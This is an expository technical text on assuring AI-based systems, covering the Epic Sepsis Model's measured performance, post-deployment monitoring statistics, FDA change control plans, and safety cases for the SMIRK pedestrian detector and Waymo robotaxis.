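Failure rates in conventional certification describe faults that nobody causes deliberately. Reading the test report for a relay in the blade machine does not make the relay more likely to fail. But an attack that succeeds once in a thousand tries today may succeed every time next month, after its inventor has improved it and shared it online. The 3/p rule does not protect against such attacks, because an attacker picks cases that the tests left out.

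Redundancy also protects less against attackers than against random failures. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 hours will rarely fail together, but an attacker can look for one image that fools two detectors. When NIST combined the scores of four good algorithms, the result beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category. But nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the combination, so the gain might be smaller against an attacker who did.

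Conventional safety work gives some attention to deliberate tampering. The hazard analysis for the blade controller, for example, included an operator who tapes down the cover switch. Engineers can usually list the few ways to defeat a switch and design against them, but there is no such short list for face recognition. For this kind of assessment, the point scores borrowed from cybersecurity are a closer precedent than the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

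## Continuous assurance of medical software

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors find the condition hard to recognise early, so many American hospitals use software that warns them about patients at risk. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had properly evaluated it. Later studies of the model illustrate most of the problems of continuous assurance, which means keeping the evidence for a system valid after people start using it.

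### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's sepsis prediction model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan checked these scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, also called recall, was therefore 33%, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

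The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team discarded scores from after the intervention.

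In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply, which argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team and that each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own staff. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Tuning does not answer the main criticism, because the AUC covers all thresholds and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. Finding the 183 patients would be a real benefit, but staff would have had to check 38 patients with alerts to find each one.

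*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for this version at other hospitals.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients in four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, with its scores hidden so that they could not influence the staff.

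| | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, four health systems | Version 2, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays or visits | 38,455 | 227,091 | 198,494 |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity at the threshold used | 33% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 82% |
| Correct alerts | 12% | 13% to 26% | 11% |
| Patients with an alert | 18% | about 5% to 19% | about 21% |

The new version is better, but by less than the table suggests. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to classify. Among patients admitted through that department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, an early sign that they suspect sepsis.

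Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan this left 30% of sepsis cases without a reliable score, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. Counting these cases as missed would have lowered the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

### Four ways to watch a model in use

Engineers compare the model's current inputs with the reference data to check whether it still receives the kind of data it was trained on. This check is fast because it doesn't require knowing which patients had sepsis. Suppose the blood count used to arrive within an hour for 80% of patients and now does so for 70%. In a sample of 1,000 patients, chance alone moves this share by little more than one percentage point, so a hospital the size of Michigan's would notice the change within four days.

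However, a change in the inputs does not always harm the model, and a model can get worse while its inputs look the same. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk score at the US Veterans Health Administration, adds that inputs tend to change together. For instance, when patients visit less often, laboratories do fewer tests.

**Tracking outcomes on a control chart.** Factories use control charts to tell a real change from ordinary variation. If the sensitivity was p at the start and a month brings n sepsis cases, the chart has limits at

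p ± 3 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Michigan had about 340 cases a month, so with p = 0.60 its limits are 52% and 68%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had about 146, so its limits are 48% and 72%. A month with a sensitivity of 50% would set off an alarm at Michigan but not at MetroHealth.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting declines. To look for a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, engineers could add 0.55 to a running total for each missed case and subtract 0.45 for each detected one, never letting the total drop below zero. At 60% sensitivity, the total tends downwards and stays near zero. At 50%, it rises by about 5 for every 100 cases until it crosses a limit.

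**Comparing subgroups.** An average can hide a decline among older patients or on one ward. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity apart from those due to how common sepsis was in each group. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care.

The hospital records each time staff dismiss an alert, and their reason. These records are available immediately, but a dismissal is weak evidence that the alert was false. If 87% of alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses all of them without looking is right 87% of the time. A sudden rise in dismissals is a reason to review a sample of them.

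### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from p₀ to p₁, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

true sepsis cases. For a fall from 60% to 50%, n is 151. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number. The waiting times below use the numbers of cases that Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues report:

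| | Sepsis cases per day | Fall to 40% (38 cases) | Fall to 50% (151 cases) | Fall to 55% (600 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory, six hospitals | 31 | 1 day | 5 days | 3 weeks |
| University of Michigan | 11 | 3 days | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| MetroHealth | 5 | 8 days | 1 month | 4 months |
| Small hospital (average of two at Mass General Brigham) | 0.3 | 4 months | 16 months | 5 years |

A decline within a subgroup takes longer to detect because there are fewer cases. Of Michigan's 1,345 cases in four months, 137 were in Black patients and 32 were in Asian patients. The hospital would need more than four months to notice a fall to 50% among Black patients and about a year and a half to notice the same fall among Asian patients.

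These figures apply to a single test. A hospital that repeated the test every month with new cases would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, which is why control charts use wider limits.

### Late labels and alarms that change the outcome

The waiting times are also calculated as if the hospital knew at once who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if staff ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened around the same time. The record needed to apply this definition may take days to complete. Billing codes come later still, after a stay that typically lasts 6 to 11 days. If nobody recognises or treats a patient's infection, the patient never meets the definition, so the case doesn't count as missed and the measured sensitivity is too high.

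An alert that leads to successful treatment also changes the outcomes that engineers use to judge the model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, and the model raises alerts for 200 patients, including 60 of the 100. Its sensitivity is 60%, and 30% of its alerts are correct. Now suppose staff prevent 30 of the 60 deteriorations. The records show 70 patients who deteriorated, 30 of them with alerts. Measured sensitivity falls to 43% and the measured share of correct alerts to 15%, although the model has not changed. If staff had prevented all 60 deteriorations, measured sensitivity would be zero.

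Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. Write D for the share of patients who deteriorate, M for the share who deteriorate without having had an alert, and C for the change in D that the alarm caused. Then

true sensitivity = 1 − M / (D − C).

In the example, D is 0.07, M is 0.04 and C is −0.03, which gives 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 60%. Nobody observes C, so the hospital has to estimate it from the effect of the treatment, and must assume that it has accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated patients. The correction worked in simulations, but it is designed for models that make one prediction per patient or stay, and Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes.

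The alternatives have drawbacks too. Hospitals could hide the alerts for randomly chosen patients, which would give data unaffected by the alerts but might harm those patients. They could track deaths instead, but deaths also depend on the season, on treatment and on whether staff trust the alerts.

Alerts can also bias the results in the opposite direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can help make its own prediction come true. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, staff saw alerts from version 2 while version 1 ran silently, which may have favoured version 2. The researchers took some reassurance from the unchanged sepsis rate after the switch, but extra diagnoses could have offset prevented cases. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham is better evidence because staff never saw the scores,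 so such feedback could not have produced its AUC of 0.89.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

When monitoring shows a decline, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model. American law has long treated retraining much as it treats a new material in an implant. The maker of a device must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. For devices that need full premarket approval, the rule is stricter, and any change affecting safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement. The maker records smaller changes in its own files and, if the device has full premarket approval, also lists them in periodic reports to the FDA. Retraining a sepsis alarm to find more cases would usually require a submission.

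Since December 2022 the law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan together with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which remain in the FDA's August 2025 version:

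- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, how often to expect it, and whether it will apply to all devices or differ between hospitals.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update to users.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

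For a sepsis alarm authorised for adults in hospital, the guidance would work out roughly like this:

| Change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer records of the same kind of patient | Yes |
| Accepting blood results from another make of analyser | Yes |
| Adding a limited new input, such as age | Yes |
| A specific claim for patients over 80, after retraining on more of them | Possibly |
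| Extending the alarm to children | Generally no, because the authorised use covers only adults |
| Predicting heart failure instead | No, because the intended use is different |
| Releasing a retrained model that failed the agreed test | No, this breaks the plan |
| Changing the test or its pass mark | Generally only with a new submission |

A maker who departs from the plan risks seizure of the product or a court order. The FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves automatically, and suggests setting boundaries for such updates. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. A new device must be compared with the older device as it was before any changes under the older device's plan, which limits gradual decline.

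Under the ordinary rule, the FDA sees the test results for a significant change before the change reaches patients. Under a plan, the FDA reviews the method once, and the maker then judges its own results. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* similarly argues that when a model is updated frequently, the updating system should be validated rather than each revision. This is reasonable if the test is good, but under a plan that measured sensitivity by Epic's original definition of sepsis, the maker could approve one poor update after another.

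A change control plan is still stricter than Bureau Veritas's rule for retrained ship detectors, because the FDA approves the pass mark beforehand.

### What the FDA has done about performance in use

A change control plan governs updates, but does not by itself reveal whether an unchanged model is getting worse. The FDA has approached that problem in several steps:

- In January 2025 it published draft guidance advising makers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports.
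- In autumn 2025 it asked for comments on how to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance. Law (2025), in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, gives 1 December as the deadline.
- In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with monitoring as one of its topics.
- In October 2026 it said it would aim to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.
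- On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation for safety in healthcare, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice.

The last step is the most promising because it could pool data across hospitals. A small hospital that needs 16 months to detect a decline from its own data could learn of it much sooner from a hundred others, although a fault found only at that hospital would not show up in the pooled data.

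Device makers' industry groups have told the FDA that existing quality management rules are enough, without new requirements, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules work best for failures that someone notices, such as a pump that stops. If a sepsis alarm fails to sound, the patient looks like any other patient with sepsis, and the failure may go unreported.

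### AssuranceOps and a retrained sepsis alarm

Software teams already automate the training, release and monitoring of models, a practice called MLOps. DNV points out that this keeps a model running without showing that it is still suitable for its purpose. Its AssuranceOps approach adds the assurance case to the same automated process. Each claim is linked to its evidence, and an event that could weaken the evidence leads to a new check. DNV describes the triggers only in general terms: changes to the system, detected problems, and new evidence that affects confidence in a claim. For a sepsis alarm they might look like this:

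| Trigger | Claim in doubt | What the hospital rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the model | It finds 60% of cases before treatment starts | Sensitivity, false alarms and subgroups on recent patients outside the training data, in a silent run beside the old version |
| The laboratory buys a new analyser | Blood results mean the same as in the training data | Paired results from the old and new analysers |
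| The control chart crosses its limit | It still finds 60% of cases | Data feeds first, then changes in patients or treatment |
| Nurses dismiss more alerts | Staff respond to alerts in time | A sample of dismissed alerts, and staffing |
| Another hospital publishes poor results | The model suits this hospital's patients | Differences between the hospitals, and a local test |

Retraining a model may also require a new alert threshold. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the score that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems, each of which had trained the model on its own data. A hospital that kept its old threshold after retraining might miss many more cases or double its alerts.

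The training data also need to be checked. If the alarm has kept certain patients from deteriorating, the new records show those patients doing well. A model trained on these records may learn to give similar patients lower scores and stop warning about them.

After a model is retrained, every claim about its accuracy needs new evidence. But as with DNV's assurance modules for ships, the hospital can reuse evidence about unchanged parts, such as how quickly an alert reaches a nurse's phone.

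### Early release or stale approval

Continuous assurance could become an excuse to sell a weak product and collect the evidence later. Its supporters, including DNV, which sells it as a service, reply that a one-off approval soon goes out of date. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues make the same point about medicine in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They argue that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurements change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an extreme case, older models behaved unpredictably.

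The history of the Epic model supports the objection more than the reply. Version 1 did badly at Michigan within about two years of its release, and the researchers attributed this to how Epic had defined sepsis, not to a later change in the patients. A control chart would not have revealed the problem, because it compares a model with its own past performance. If the sensitivity had been 33% from the start, the chart would have shown a steady 33%. An independent test before sale would have found the problem. Drift may be slow. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUC of version 2 every week for over five months and found no drift, although that is a short period.

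It is also doubtful whether the monitoring takes place. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that over 1,600 AI devices are authorised. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models had plans for surveillance after release. The share with published results is probably lower, since a plan may never produce any. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

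A promise to monitor a device should not lower the standard for selling it. A silent trial at each hospital is a sensible addition, because version 2's results differed more between hospitals than they did over time at Mass General Brigham. Monitoring is still necessary afterwards, but someone needs the authority to act on what it finds. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

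## Safety cases for automatic braking and robotaxis

Robotaxis and cars that brake automatically for pedestrians both need a safety case. Carmakers usually keep theirs confidential, but a Swedish research project has published a complete one for a pedestrian detector, and the robotaxi company Waymo has published its method and crash data.

The car industry divides safety assurance among three standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera system fails to recognise a person in unusual clothes. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both to AI components and adds guidance on data, training and the safety argument.

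### Goals, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how the engineers divide it into smaller goals. Context states the conditions under which a claim holds. At the bottom of the diagram are the solutions, which is the notation's word for evidence. Simplified and written as a list, the top of the published case for the pedestrian detector looks like this:

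- Goal: the detector meets its safety requirements.
  - Context: a country road on a clear day, a speed of up to 70 km/h, and no more than one pedestrian.
  - Assumption: the hazard analysis produced the right requirements.
  - Strategy: argue separately about missed pedestrians and needless braking.
    - Goal: the detector recognises pedestrians. Solution: test results.
    - Goal: the detector rejects objects unlike its training data. Solution: a guard against unfamiliar images.

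The layout makes gaps visible, because a goal without a solution stands out. It does not reveal whether the statements are true.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, supplies templates for such arguments in six stages. (The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems.) Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied it to their detector, SMIRK, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*:

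| Stage | What the engineers have to show | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the car's safety requirements depend on the model | Hazard analysis, description of the car and its ODD |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model follow from those on the car | Formal inspection by the project partners |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Scripts that generate and check the images |
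| 4. Learning | The type of model and the training suit the task | Development log, internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development | Tests by engineers who did not develop the model |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is in the car | Simulated drives, log of known errors |

The stages call for 34 documents, data sets and other items, even for a single detector on an empty road. The stages also form a loop, so if verification shows that the model misses people in some conditions, the engineers may have to go back and change the requirements or collect more data.

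### SMIRK's requirements, data and guard

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers forbid its use in real cars. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the guard, checks whether the image resembles the training data. If the guard accepts the image and a simple plausibility check succeeds, the car brakes at full power.

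According to the hazard analysis, SMIRK needs a guard because braking for no reason can be fatal and the driver has almost no chance of preventing it. Missing a pedestrian can also be fatal, but the driver can still brake.

The project generated its images with eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, for a total of 4,928. The developers trained the detector on three of the figures: a man in casual clothes, a businessman and a woman in business casual. They kept a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for the final test, so the detector could not pass by memorising the figures it was trained on. The limited range of other objects is a weakness, because the simulator contains only what the developers add and the detector has never had to tell a person from a deer or a road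 sign.

The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. This is drift detection applied to one image at a time. Once the guard rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

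### The guard and the road worker

These are the results on the final test data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

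Without the guard, the detector produces too many false detections. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement with the guard, but the numbers do not fully support this. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences must contain no more than one miss, but the limit in the test results is 3%. SMIRK's result of 2.3% is within that limit but does not meet the written requirement.

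The average rate of missed pedestrians also obscures a higher rate for the road worker. The guard rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, all of them within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these show the road worker. Each of the three pedestrian figures appears in about a third of the images, so SMIRK misses the road worker in roughly 8% of the images that show this figure within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group and show that SMIRK meets the limits for them, but it misses children in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres.

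The likely reason is that nobody in the training data wore work clothes. The guard rejected something unfamiliar, as its designers intended, but it was a person, and people in work clothes often stand on roads. When the guard rejects an image, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. That is a reasonable fallback for driver assistance, but it wouldn't work in a robotaxi, which has no driver.

The simulated drives did not expose the problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, and again when the team repeated them with small random changes. Only eight of these 50 runs included the road worker, and eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

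The car using SMIRK also hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. Both count as passes because the test required only that the car start to brake. In one of them, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second before the collision. Full braking over that distance should have slowed the car much more, so perhaps the radar reported the pedestrian late. The test would not have shown this, because it measured SMIRK's delay from the radar's first report.

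### The weakest step

The car's safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The model's requirement is 93% correct detections. The link between these two requirements is the weakest step in the safety argument. The 93% figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the evidence for it is feasibility tests and the project's own inspection. Pai derived the requirement for the runway sign detector from a tolerable failure rate, but nobody did this for SMIRK, so even perfect test results would not show that a detector meeting its requirements makes the car safe.

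### Waymo's safety case

UL 4600 is the main standard on safety cases for vehicles without a human driver. It lists the topics a case has to cover but sets no pass marks. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo (2023), adopts the standard's definition of a safety case. The paper describes how Waymo builds its case but does not include the case itself.

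Waymo's top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle and its equipment, behavioural hazards from the way it drives, and operational hazards from services such as remote assistance and maintenance. Waymo writes its claims in tables instead of diagrams. It then checks the credibility of the argument from the top down, checks the credibility of the evidence from the bottom up, and checks that its teams do what the documents describe.

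Before each release, Waymo reviews the new configuration against twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. These are three of them:

- Collision avoidance: in simulated conflicts that other road users start, Waymo compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. Each group of scenarios has a minimum score.
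- Predicted collision risk: Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with human rates.
- Rules of the road: engineers turn traffic laws into testable requirements, set minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and compare the expected rate of violations with a target for the rules they have given priority.

Waymo does not combine these results into a single risk figure, which the paper says is not yet possible for such a complex system. Approval therefore depends on judgement. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot check whether a release met them.

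Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, one of the German TÜV organisations, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff. They found that the programme followed an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases and the international standard ISO 15026-2. They also audited the remote assistance service, visiting the site for several days. The announcement does not mention UL 4600 or any test of the vehicles. The audit is third-party evidence that Waymo manages its safety case properly, but it does not certify that the cars are safe.

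### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash regardless of fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts and ignore any uncertainty in the human rates.

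| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The human rates come from police reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have nearly four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo does not correct for time of day because it lacks the mileage data to do so.

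For injuries of any severity, Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably makes its advantage on them look smaller than it is. The figure for serious injuries could also change as police reports arrive, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it has one. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

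The choice of which human drivers to compare against is more debatable. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, which is right for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries. Somebody who never drinks and drives might prefer a comparison with careful drivers, but nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover. Insurance data do allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

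The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers is strong, but it is weaker for any particular version of the software because the cars drove the 271 million miles using many different releases.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure formula to fatal crashes in 2016. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, it would have to drive

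3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Waymo has now driven almost exactly this distance, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's car did not cause the crash, but the human statistics also include drivers who were not at fault. A single death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles.

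Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, these would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Waymo would need more than 30 years to drive that far at five million miles a week. If its cars are safer than human drivers, it would need to drive even further to record 96 deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

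Other evidence can fill part of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Statisticians can combine such prior evidence with miles driven safely on the road. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) mentions one method, conservative Bayesian inference, which simplifies the calculation without overestimating safety.

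### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because a software fault could make them pass such buses after slowing or stopping. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. The recall was a software update, which Waymo said it had completed on 17 November, before it filed the paperwork.

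The update does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026 the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after it. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has received no fines over school buses since March 2026, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

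Waymo's safety case included a criterion on traffic laws, which was public seven months before the recall. But the criterion relies on selected scenarios and on targets for the rules that engineers have prioritized, and Waymo has not said whether stopping for school buses was among them. The safety case probably missed a detail within a topic it covered. For example, a car that stops for the bus and then drives on may pass a test that checks only whether it stops.

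The crash data could not have revealed the fault either. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Violations per encounter would have been a better measure. If the fleet met 100 stopped school buses a day, 30 school days without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000. A large fleet can therefore test such a fix within weeks if someone counts the encounters.

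The case also supports the argument in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a lower total risk than human drivers is not enough. The paper lists negligence and the transfer of risk from one group to another among the complications. For example, a robotaxi fleet could prevent hundreds of injuries among adults but expose children at bus stops to a new danger, and few parents would accept that trade even if total injuries fell.

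### Cruise after October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise corrected the software, but its account of the accident did the company more lasting damage. Its first statements left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise employees had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection but had not told them about the dragging. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the accident. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and a month later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

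A safety case is a company's own account of its evidence, so it is of little use to a regulator who cannot rely on it. Cruise's failure also affects how far the crash statistics can be trusted, because comparisons like Waymo's depend on reports that companies submit to NHTSA themselves.

### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, which the first section calls a declaration. NHTSA does not approve a car before sale, but it can investigate afterwards and order a recall. States can also require permits, as California does. In 2021 Waymo proposed that manufacturers also certify their own safety cases, as the first step of a phased system.

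In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles and a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours of operation without a death. At an average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's vehicles have driven about 18 million hours in total.

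A European authority therefore has to rely on documents, audits and a limited number of tests, as with aircraft software. The advantage of the European system is that someone outside the company examines the safety argument before the cars carry passengers. The American system gathers evidence from the road sooner, but other road users bear the risk. Prior approval would have helped with a fault like the one involving school buses only if the examiners had thought to ask what the car does after it has stopped.

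### Do safety cases confirm what their authors believe?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. She says engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and should instead try to show that it is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to find such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the work on the safety case had been careless and that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades.

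SMIRK's safety case has a milder form of the same problem. It showed that the average met the limit, but did not check which people the guard was rejecting. The case is unusually open, and outsiders can find the problem with the road worker only because so much was published.

One response is to include doubts in the argument. For each claim, engineers list the reasons it might be false, called defeaters, and accept the claim only once they have answered them. For the claim that SMIRK's guard does not endanger pedestrians, a defeater might be "unless someone wears clothes that are missing from the training data". Answering it would have required separate results for the road worker. For Waymo, a defeater might have been "unless the car stops for the bus and then drives on".

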